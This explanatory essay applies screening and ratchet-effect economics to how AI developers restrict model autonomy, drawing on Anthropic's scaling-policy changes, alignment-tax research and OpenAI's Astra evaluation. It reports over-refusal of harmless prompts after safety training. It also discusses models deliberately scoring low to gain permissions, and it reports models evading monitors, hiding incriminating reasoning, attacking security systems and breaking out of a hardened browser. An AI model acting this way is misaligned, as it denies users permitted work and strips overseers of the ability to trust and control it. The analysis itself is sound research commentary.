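The first part is due to private information. In it, η₁ is the system's initial type, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, t is the period, and ρ, which is below 1, measures how much of the type carries over from one period to the next. The second part is due to hidden action. In it, q° is the control the developer would grant if private information were the only problem, and L is the limit on rewards. The preference parameters are β, which measures how much the developer gains from use and control together, and γ, which measures how strongly the system resists leaving its preferred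 intensity.

For example, suppose β = 1, γ = 5, ρ = 0.5, L = 0.6, the preferred intensity is 0.2, and the system's type happens to stay at 0.6. The efficient amount of control is then 1 in every period.

| Period | Control lost to private information | Control lost to hidden action | Control granted | Control granted if the type were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
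| 3 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Much later | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the first period, the developer restricts the model almost entirely because it doesn't know the model's type. Later, the loss from private information shrinks, while the loss from hidden action grows because a system with more control is harder for the developer to steer.

In the model, hidden action rather than information rents explains a lasting restriction on the most capable system. If the system's type starts at 1 and stays there, the efficient amount of control is 1.5. Private information doesn't reduce this amount, because no higher type exists that could gain by posing as this one. Hidden action reduces it by 0.18 in every period, so the developer grants the system 1.32, as it would if it knew the type.

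The first loss fades because the rent comes from what the system knows when it accepts the terms. At that point, neither the system nor the developer knows how the system's type will later change, so the developer can allow for those changes in the terms, as the principal could with an agent that signed before learning its own cost. As the starting type becomes a poorer guide to the current one, restricting control does less to reduce the rent. In this example, control would expand on the same schedule even if the developer had no record of the system's conduct, so the system is not earning trust through good conduct.

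It is doubtful that this carries over well to AI. A model's capability stays the same until its developer retrains it, so ρ may be close to 1. At ρ = 0.95, the loss due to private information takes about 14 periods to halve. Tian also assumes that the system can refuse the terms only at the start. If it could refuse later as well, for instance by evading control, it would earn new rents from what it had learned since. The rent in Tian's model is money the developer would otherwise have kept. If the rent cost the developer nothing, the first loss would disappear and the second would remain.

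The developer must also set out the whole schedule at the start. A human approval requirement is looser because the developer fixes only the need for approval, and the reviewer decides on each step after seeing it.

Approval can even let the developer give a system more access. Tian points out that hidden action stops being a problem if the developer can assign the action directly, though observing it may not be enough. If reviewers could decide how the strongest system used its control, the developer could grant it the full 1.5 instead of 1.32. Whether that produces more value overall depends on what the reviewers' time costs and how much they slow the work.

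## Can a developer keep to restrictions it will later want to lift?

The developer in Tian's model of staged autonomy announces a schedule at the start and keeps to it. The principal in the running example does the same with its menu. Both promises are hard to keep. A screening distortion leaves worthwhile work undone to influence what the agent reveals, and once the agent has revealed its type, the principal and the agent can both gain by doing that work.

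### How renegotiation undoes the cut

In the running example, an agent that chooses 4 units for 16 shows that it is the less capable type, because the capable agent takes the 8 units for 24. The principal can now propose 6 units for 24 instead. This raises the surplus from 16 to 18, and the agent still breaks even. The principal can keep the extra 2 or share it, so neither side has a reason to refuse.

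But a capable agent that expects this revision can take the smaller contract, wait, and make 12 instead of 8. To prevent that, the principal must pay it 28 for its 8 units. The rent is then back at 12, and the principal's expected payoff falls from 20 to 19, the same as if it had never planned a cut. *Renegotiation and Information Revelation over Time* (Dewatripont, 1989) analysed this problem for labour contracts, and *Adverse Selection and Renegotiation in Procurement* (Laffont and Tirole, 1990) did so for government purchasing.

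If the agent starts work as soon as it has chosen, there is no time to renegotiate, but the problem arises when the relationship continues. Suppose the agent does two identical jobs, and the two sides can agree to revise the contract after the first. The principal can hold the less capable agent to 4 units on the first job, but everyone knows the order for the second will be 6. The capable agent's rent is 8 on the first job and 12 on the second, and the principal gets 39 in total instead of 40.

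The principal may even prefer not to learn the agent's type too early. Suppose the second job counts five times as much as the first. If the agent reveals its type on the first job, the principal gets 20 + 5 × 19 = 115. If the principal instead offers both types the same contract on the first job, 6 units for 24, it learns nothing and gets only 18, but it can then offer the original menu for the second job, for a total of 18 + 5 × 20 = 118. Laffont and Tirole found that under the best arrangement, the capable agent may reveal its type only some of the time.

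A developer would face the same difficulty if it gave a low-scoring AI system few tools, concluded from the score that the system was weak, and then relaxed the limits. A strong system that had deliberately scored low could get more tools just by waiting.

Restrictions that prevent harm to the developer don't have this weakness. In the earlier example with accident losses, the principal cut the less capable agent's order from 6 units to 5 as a precaution and from 5 to 3 to save rent. After learning the agent's type, the principal would want to go back to 5 units but not to 6. It would keep the precaution even without a promise, because it would bear the accident losses itself.

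### The ratchet effect

Renegotiation requires both sides to agree, so it can't leave the capable agent worse off than its contract guaranteed. But a principal that has promised nothing about the second job can use what it learned from the first to impose harsher terms.

If the capable agent does 8 units of work for 24 on the first job, it makes a profit of 8. The principal then knows the agent's cost and pays only that cost, 16, for the same work on the second job, so the agent makes no further profit. If the agent does 4 units for 16 on the first job, it also makes 8, but the principal mistakes it for the less capable type. The principal then offers 24 for 6 units on the second job, which gives the agent another 12. The agent therefore makes 20 in total if it hides its ability, compared with 8 if it shows it.

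Economists call this the ratchet effect. The name comes from central planning, where planners raised a factory's target once it had exceeded the old one, so managers learned to produce less than they could. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) modelled the effect in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*.

The principal could raise the capable agent's pay for the first job by 12, to 36 for 8 units. But the less capable agent could then do those 8 units at a cost of 32, keep the remaining 4, and refuse the second job. Laffont and Tirole (1988) identified this "take-the-money-and-run" strategy in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*. The best first-job menu that deters it and still gets both types to reveal themselves is 9 units for 36 or 3 units for 12. This menu requires too much work from the capable agent and too little from the other. Laffont and Tirole also showed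 that with a continuous range of types, no first-job menu gets every type to reveal itself.

The table compares the principal's best results when both types reveal themselves on the first of two equally important jobs.

| What the principal can promise about the second job | Less capable agent's units, first job | Less capable agent's units, second job | Capable agent's total rent | Principal's total payoff |
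|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms that nobody can change | 4 | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| Terms that both sides can agree to change | 4 | 6 | 20 | 39 |
| Nothing, but a weak agent can't pose as a capable one | 4 | 6 | 20 | 39 |
| Nothing, and either type can pose as the other | 3 | 6 | 18 | 38.5 |

AI systems are closest to the third row. A strong system can still hide its capability, but a weak system can't take the payment and then leave, because it can't do the work required to earn it.

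### When high scores bring tighter permissions

A developer that tightens permissions as scores rise gives its systems the same incentive to underperform that the planner gave the factory manager. In Tian's model, the system that scored 0.4 below its capability would score only 0.2 below if it placed half as much weight on later deployment.

The developer in that model could get honest scores by promising not to use them in deployment decisions. But an honest high score would tempt it to break the promise. Tian leaves the case of limited commitment for later work.

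Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes deliberately underperformed, but a ratchet effect also requires a model to care about what happens later. A model might care about its own deployment, but it is less clear that it would give anything up for the sake of a successor's permissions, since the successor may want different things. If the developer retires models that score badly, a model that wants to stay in use also has a reason to score well.

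Even when systems do hold back, the developer may lose little by being unable to commit. Take the example in which bias rises with capability and the best common cap is 0.749. If the developer promises nothing, the strongest systems score about 0.749 to avoid the tighter cap that an honest score would bring. The developer then knows only that it faces some system with at least that capability, and the best cap for that group is again 0.749. (This assumes that the developer is just as suspicious of slightly higher scores.)

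The developer therefore ends up with the same permissions whether it can commit or not. Bergemann and colleagues point to work by Hart and colleagues on when voluntary disclosure of evidence can match the outcome of a committed rule. Without commitment, the developer in this example loses the honest score, which it may need for other decisions, such as how well to protect the model from theft.

### Rival principals

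With several principals, the distortion may disappear even if each of them can keep its promises. Suppose two principals compete for the agents in the running example, and each pays the full value of the work minus a fixed margin of 10. An agent is then paid 38 for 8 units or 32 for 6. The capable agent nets 22 on the larger contract and would net 20 on the smaller, so it has no reason to imitate the less capable agent. The less capable agent nets 8 on the smaller contract. A principal that cut that contract to 4 units would lose 2 of surplus and save no rent.

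*Competitive Price Discrimination* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2001) and *Nonlinear Pricing with Random Participation* (Rochet and Stole, 2002) derive this result for competing sellers. It holds if every buyer purchases from one of the sellers and a buyer's preference for a particular seller is unrelated to its taste for quality. If some buyers would rather buy nothing, part of the distortion can remain.

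The result doesn't carry over directly to AI developers, because a system can't leave one developer to work for another. Developers' competition for customers may reduce distortions in their basic and premium versions, but it doesn't raise the payoff a system can get elsewhere.

The absence of distortion is also good for society only if the parties to the contract bear all the costs. Suppose each unit of work does 3 of harm to outsiders. The best orders for society would then be 5 units from the capable agent and 3 from the less capable one. Competing principals order 8 and 6. A single principal orders 8 and 4, cutting the less capable agent's order only to save rent, but the cut also reduces the harm to outsiders. Net of this harm, the less capable agent's work is worth 4 to society under the single principal and nothing under competition.

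A developer that wants to protect outsiders also has to consider how its customers will respond if it withholds work. Suppose its own system does 3 units of harm per unit of work and a rival's does 5. If customers move a share r of the withheld work to the rival, each unit withheld changes total harm by 5r − 3. Withholding therefore reduces harm if customers move less than 60 percent of the work and increases it if they move more.

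### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used an argument of this form in February 2026 to explain why it was giving up a pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that this meant pausing if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

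The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, they would set the pace of development and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

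In terms of the example, Anthropic expects r to be high and its rivals' systems to be more harmful than its own. The argument depends on both, and both are hard to measure. A pause could also do good in ways the example omits, such as persuading rivals or governments to act.

In a post accompanying the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as security against the most capable state attackers.

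Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Economists often use the story to explain why someone might want to limit their own later choices.

Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay developing and deploying "highly capable" models. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all those with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. These are roughly the cases in which customers couldn't turn to a more dangerous system instead. But Anthropic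 judges the evidence itself, and neither promise applies if the evidence is unclear.

Later revisions, up to version 3.4 in July 2026, did not restore the original pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy updates page that the April revision made clear the company was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises don't cover.

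Anthropic also adjusted the trigger for those promises. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. In July the company specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were only keeping overall progress steady while other factors slowed it down. Anthropic presented this as a clarification of a hard-to-define concept. It may well be, but the company could also weaken its promises by changing the threshold they depend on.

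Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among his reasons for doubting Anthropic, because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting a Californian AI safety law. Mowshowitz agreed that these were sacrifices but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

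Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but it is weaker evidence about when it will do so. A screening scheme requires the company's choices to be predictable, because the agent must know in advance how the principal will respond to what the agent reveals.

The company has since taken further voluntary steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The recommendation is part of a framework that Amodei wants lawmakers to enact, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One would expect this gap if restraint hurts a company more when its rivals don't share it, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for starting with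 a short period.

Amodei also argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to adopt safer practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he accepts that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

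The original pledge was meant to limit catastrophic harm rather than an AI system's rent, so it was not a screening distortion, and the episode is evidence only about whether a developer can bind itself. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards that its policy required for some models, and it found the cost reasonable. But it withdrew the promises that it expected to be much harder to keep alone, before it had to act on them. This looks like the behaviour of a principal that foresees it will want to change the terms.

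The ambiguity of the tests would have been a problem even for a company fully committed to its promise, because nobody can reliably keep a promise if they can't measure whether its conditions have been met. With only one company and several reasons given at once, we can't tell how much each reason contributed.

The policy also binds Anthropic less than a contract would. The board can approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and nobody outside has to agree. Publicity exposes a retreat but does not prevent it. For example, Anthropic publicly grades itself on safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, including a test of its defences against misuse that it finished almost three months early.

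A law that applied to every developer would be harder for any one of them to revise. It would also weaken the argument about rivals, because customers would find it harder to get the withheld work from a less restricted system.

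## How does the tradeoff between rent and efficiency relate to the alignment tax?

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because it expected less careful rivals to gain from its restraint. AI researchers call the cost behind this worry the alignment tax. It is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time to have an aligned system, one that tries to do what people want, instead of an unaligned one. A principal that orders less from the less capable agent also gives something up, because it can't rely on what the agent tells it. But people measure the two costs from different starting points, so the same change can be a loss from one starting point and a gain from the other.

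### What the tax compares

According to Wiktionary's entry on *alignment tax*, the term goes back to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano saw a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent. He described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

*Alignment tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, also compares an aligned system with an unaligned alternative. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system, so it has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other extreme, alignment eliminates all of the system's performance. Between these extremes, either developers must be willing to accept the tax or researchers must find ways to reduce it.

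The alignment tax is hard to measure because often nobody has built the unaligned alternative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) instead tested the same models with and without a long prompt containing fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. On a language test, it made models of every size slightly worse. Askell and colleagues therefore wrote of alignment "bonuses" as well as taxes, but warned that methods more intensive than a prompt might still impose a tax.

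In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) divided competitiveness into performance, cost and date, and judged a system's performance against competing systems. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike (2022) divided the alignment tax similarly. A performance tax is what a model loses on some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

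Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the baseline's performance. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. His example for the other two taxes was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built on GPT-3 to follow instructions better. He guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The first round of alignment took about nine months, and by the time he wrote, OpenAI could complete a round in three.

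The performance tax on InstructGPT was negative for most uses. People preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original model wasn't trained to help them. Leike, who made this comparison, noted that it left out content restrictions, which could add to the tax if a model refused legitimate requests. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment could improve performance more generally.

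### The running example as one account

In the running example, a principal that knows each agent's type gets the whole expected surplus of 25. When only the agent knows its type, the principal gets part of the 25, the agent keeps part as rent, and the rest is lost because worthwhile work goes undone.

| Units ordered from the capable and the less capable agent | Principal's payoff | Expected rent | Lost surplus |
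|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6, types known | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 6, types hidden | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 and 4, types hidden | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 and 0, types hidden | 16 | 0 | 9 |

The size of the alignment tax depends on whose losses we count. In Christiano's account, the tax falls on the person who insists on alignment. The principal would get 25 if it knew the types. Under the best menu it gets 5 less, because it loses 4 in rent and 1 in surplus. Someone who cares equally about both sides would count only the 1 in lost surplus.

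A benchmark would give a different result because it measures the work but not what the work costs. When the principal cuts the order from 6 units to 4, the average value of the work falls by 11 percent, from 45 to 40. But the agents' costs also fall by an average of 4, so the surplus falls by only 1. Leike's measure in extra computing is closer to the economic loss because it expresses the shortfall as a cost.

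The last row partly resembles LessWrong's maximum tax, because the principal loses the entire surplus of 18 that the less capable agent could have produced. The principal loses nothing on the capable agent, and an average over both types would hide this difference.

### What better information is worth

In both the rent-efficiency tradeoff and the alignment tax, someone gives up value because they can't trust a system with its full scope, and better information reduces the loss. A perfect test of the agent's type would be worth up to 5 to the principal, of which 1 would be new surplus and 4 would be rent the agent no longer received. A principal may therefore spend more on finding out the agent's type than the recovered work is worth. If the developer loses nothing when the agent receives rent, the developer already gets 25 without a test and would spend nothing on one.

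An imperfect test also benefits the principal, but it can increase the amount of worthwhile work that goes undone. Suppose a test identifies the agent's type correctly three times out of four, and the agent can't influence the result. The principal orders 5⅓ units from the less capable type, instead of 4, when the result points to that type, and orders nothing from it when the result points to the capable type. The principal's average payoff rises from 20 to about 21.3, and the expected rent falls from 4 to 1.3. But the lost surplus rises from 1 to 2.3, because a quarter of the less capable agents now get no work.

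A developer could therefore improve its evaluations, become better off, and still leave more of its systems' useful work undone than before.

### Why a distortion is not quite a tax

The cut from 6 units to 4 raises the principal's payoff from 19 to 20. If we took the undistorted menu as the baseline, the cut would be a negative alignment tax. The principal needs no persuading to make the cut, but may struggle to keep to it once the agent has revealed its type.

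Researchers worry about the alignment tax because developers may refuse to accept it. Leike argued that customers who care about a capability will move to a competitor whose less aligned model does better on it, and that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he noted that the products differed in other ways.

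Leike thought developers could bear a far larger tax where there is no competition. If using AI for alignment research cost 1 percent as much as developing the next system, a 1,000 percent tax would raise that to only 11 percent.

The tax also includes costs unrelated to private information. A developer that knew everything about its model would still have to wait for training to finish and pay people to rate answers. If these costs are fixed, they don't affect how much the principal orders. For example, if alignment cost the principal 2 regardless of its order, every payoff in the table would fall by 2 and the best menu would still be 8 and 4 units.

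An alignment tax on each unit of work can increase the distortion. Suppose that the principal compensates agents with computing capacity, and that alignment raises the capacity needed per unit by a quarter, from 2 to 2.5 for the capable agent and from 4 to 5 for the less capable one. A principal that knew the agents' types would order 7.5 units from the capable agent and 5 from the other. One that didn't would order 7.5 and 2.5, so the cut it makes to save rent grows from 2 units to 2.5. The cut grows because the capable agent's rent on each unit equals the gap between the two agents' capacity needs, which the tax has widened.

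### Alignment and interpretability

A developer can limit the damage from a biased system by making it less biased, or by finding out more precisely how biased it is. Bergemann and colleagues compare the two in a model where all systems are fully capable and differ only in bias, and the developer knows only how likely each bias is. The bias has mean b̄ and variance σ², which measures the developer's uncertainty. They call a system more interpretable when σ² is lower.

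In these terms, as long as no system's bias exceeds it, the best common cap is

ā* = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²).

The expression under the root is the average squared bias. When a bias of 0.1 and a bias of 0.3 are equally likely, b̄ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, which gives the cap of about 0.78 from the earlier example. The developer's average loss under the cap is

L* = (b̄² + σ²) − ⅔(b̄² + σ²)^(3/2) − ⅔E[b³],

where E[b³] is the average of the cubed bias. The first term is the loss without a cap, since a system with bias b would then miss the right action by b every time. The other two terms are what the cap saves. In the example, the loss falls from 0.050 to about 0.033.

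If the developer knew each system's bias and could cap the two kinds separately, its loss would still be about 0.031. Private information therefore accounts for about 0.002 of the 0.033 loss, and only better alignment could remove the rest.

In the formula for the cap, alignment and interpretability are substitutes, because a fall in b̄² loosens the cap exactly as much as an equal fall in σ². A developer that knew every system had a bias of 0.224 would choose the same cap of 0.78. Someone who saw only the cap couldn't tell whether the developer was sure of a moderate bias or unsure between a small one and a large one. But the developer's loss would be about 0.035 with the known bias and 0.033 in the mixed case, because a cap helps most against large biases, and the mixed group contains some.

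Bergemann and colleagues find that alignment and interpretability are complements, meaning that improving either makes the other more valuable. A well-aligned system gets more freedom, so the developer gains more from being sure that the freedom is safe. The table applies their formulas to systems whose bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below the average.

| Average bias | Common cap | Loss under the cap | Saving if every system had the average bias | Saving if the developer could identify each system's bias |
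|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.0154 | 0.0068 | 0.0008 |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.0332 | 0.0039 | 0.0019 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.0549 | 0.0009 | 0.0029 |
| 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.0648 | −0.0006 | 0.0034 |

The fourth column shows the complementarity, since removing the spread saves most when the average bias is low. Removing it does harm when the average bias is more than half the cap, as in the last row, because the spread included some systems that were only mildly biased and used their discretion well.

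This result depends on an unusual meaning of interpretability. In the fourth column, systems with biases of 0.1 and 0.3 all become systems with a bias of 0.2. A different training method might do that, but examining a model's internal workings reveals whether its bias is 0.1 or 0.3 without changing it. The last column gives the value of that knowledge, which is never negative and rises with the average bias. If interpretability means identifying each system's bias, then alignment and interpretability are substitutes in value too, because there is less to gain from telling systems apart when none of them is very biased.

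The model is more reliable as a guide to choosing between training methods. Bergemann and colleagues consider a developer that can reduce the average bias only by accepting more uncertainty. In their example, a developer that can't restrict its systems chooses an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. One that can set a cap chooses an average of about 0.28 and accepts a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap limits the damage from the most biased systems.

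### What safety training costs

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the tax on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They took a model already trained to reason and trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. One set of examples contained long reasoning, and the other contained a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. They then tested the model on mathematics and science questions, and on 1,000 harmful prompts.

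| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The direct refusals made the model safest but left it worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. The performance tax was therefore large, but the development tax was tiny, since the safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, not counting data preparation.

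The size of the tax also depended on the model. A second model, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lost only 1 percentage point on the science test when Huang and colleagues trained it on the long refusals, but the share of its answers that were harmful also fell less, from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A third model lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost little because a related model had written the training examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method rewrites the safety examples to resemble the output of the model being trained. The paper reports that applying this method to the direct refusals improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent over ordinary training, and that models lose more accuracy when the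 examples are less like their own output. Much of the tax that Huang and colleagues measured may therefore come from unsuitable training data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) had defined the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, a definition that now looks too strong.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before alignment, and counts any improvement as a tax of zero. Its method trains a model on safety and reasoning together, and removes the part of any safety update that would undo progress on reasoning. Average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge went from 45.9 to 47.4 for the smallest model, from 65.5 to 64.8 for the next, and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion parameters. Safety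 scores rose by 28 to 52 points.

These averages make the tax look close to zero, but the middle model lost 6 points on one of the coding tests, and small gains on other tests offset part of that loss in its average. The comparison with the original model also favors the method, because Sun and colleagues gave their models extra reasoning training. A model with the same reasoning training and no safety training might have scored higher than the original.

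The same model also began to refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested it on prompts that look dangerous but aren't. The original model refused 4.7 percent of them. The aligned model refused 22.3 percent when its training included harmless examples meant to prevent this, and 47.7 percent when it didn't. Judging by its safety scores, the version trained without those examples was the one that kept its reasoning ability so well. Ordinary requests would produce far fewer false refusals, because Sun and colleagues chose prompts that a model is likely to misjudge.

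False refusals resemble the lost surplus in the running example more closely than lower test scores do, because the model could have done the work and private information is the reason it didn't. But here the user holds the private information. The model can't tell a harmless user from a dangerous one, so it refuses both. The developer accepts this to prevent harm, not to limit the AI's rent. The lower reasoning scores show that training damaged an ability. That damage would happen even if the developer knew the model's type, so the scores don't measure rent either.

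### What unused autonomy costs

Approval steps and permissions limit how far a model can use its abilities without reducing the abilities themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied these limits in millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with agents that customers built on its models.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

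This would make sense if the original restriction came partly from users not knowing what the agent could do. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and some may have taken a while to change the default.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models weren't the only cause. It described a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

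The overhang is a gap in scope and shouldn't be read as lost surplus. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, perhaps because most tasks are short. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that one of Anthropic's models could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic points out, that figure measures how hard a task is for a human, so we can't compare it directly with how long an agent runs. The staff figures don't isolate the effect of autonomy either, because the models and the product were also improving.

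Data on the customers' agents indirectly suggest that approval is burdensome. Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may also take on more of the complex work. If the first explanation is right, people drop approval where it would interrupt the most work, even though mistakes there may be harder to spot. Measuring the lost surplus would require giving people the same tasks with and without approval, and weighing the time saved against the mistakes that approval would have caught.

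## Do the restrictions that developers imposed in 2025 and 2026 fit the rent explanation?

Developers' restrictions are easier to study than users' choices about whether Claude Code must ask for approval, because developers often explain their reasons and users usually don't record theirs. Anthropic added stricter safeguards to some models in May 2025. In 2026 it released one model in two versions with different safeguards. OpenAI limited what its strongest model would do in cybersecurity, suspended its own staff's use of another model and cancelled the release of a third.

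These restrictions are screening distortions only if the developer gave up worthwhile work in order to make it less rewarding for one type to pass as another.

### A restriction that followed a measurement

In summer 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "high" in its safety rules.

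By 1 September it had an answer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by security experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

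OpenAI released Astra widely two days later but planned to limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to approved defenders. It had trained the model to refuse 91.5 percent of requests that used tricks to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model would refuse requests on a wider range of subjects from accounts that OpenAI considered risky. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", including for people defending computer systems, so it did give up useful work by restricting the model.

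The main objection to the rent explanation is that OpenAI had already measured Astra's capability. The principal in the running example orders less from an apparently weak agent because a capable one could pose as weak and take the same contract. Astra's measured capability put it in OpenAI's highest category, and the company restricted it for that reason. Under the standard model, the principal would have lifted the restriction once the agent was proven to have the highest ability.

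The three weeks of doubt in August do little to weaken this objection. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release then, but an unmeasured ability is private information only if the model can exploit the developer's ignorance. The answer turned out to be the more worrying one, but OpenAI went ahead with the release because it thought its safeguards had become good enough.

### What the tests left hidden

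A capability test doesn't show what a model would do unwatched or what its users intend. OpenAI justified the safeguards by saying that malicious people might use Astra to attack computer systems, and that Astra might do so without anyone asking. A defender of the rent explanation can therefore reply that the model's alignment and the user's intent were still hidden.

The evidence on Astra's alignment was mixed. OpenAI set up tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

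But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. It could underperform in an evaluation undetected when OpenAI instructed it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. These tests show that Astra can hide what it is doing, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would choose to. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI ranked the two models the other way round, so outsiders, at least, had good reason to be unsure about Astra's alignment.

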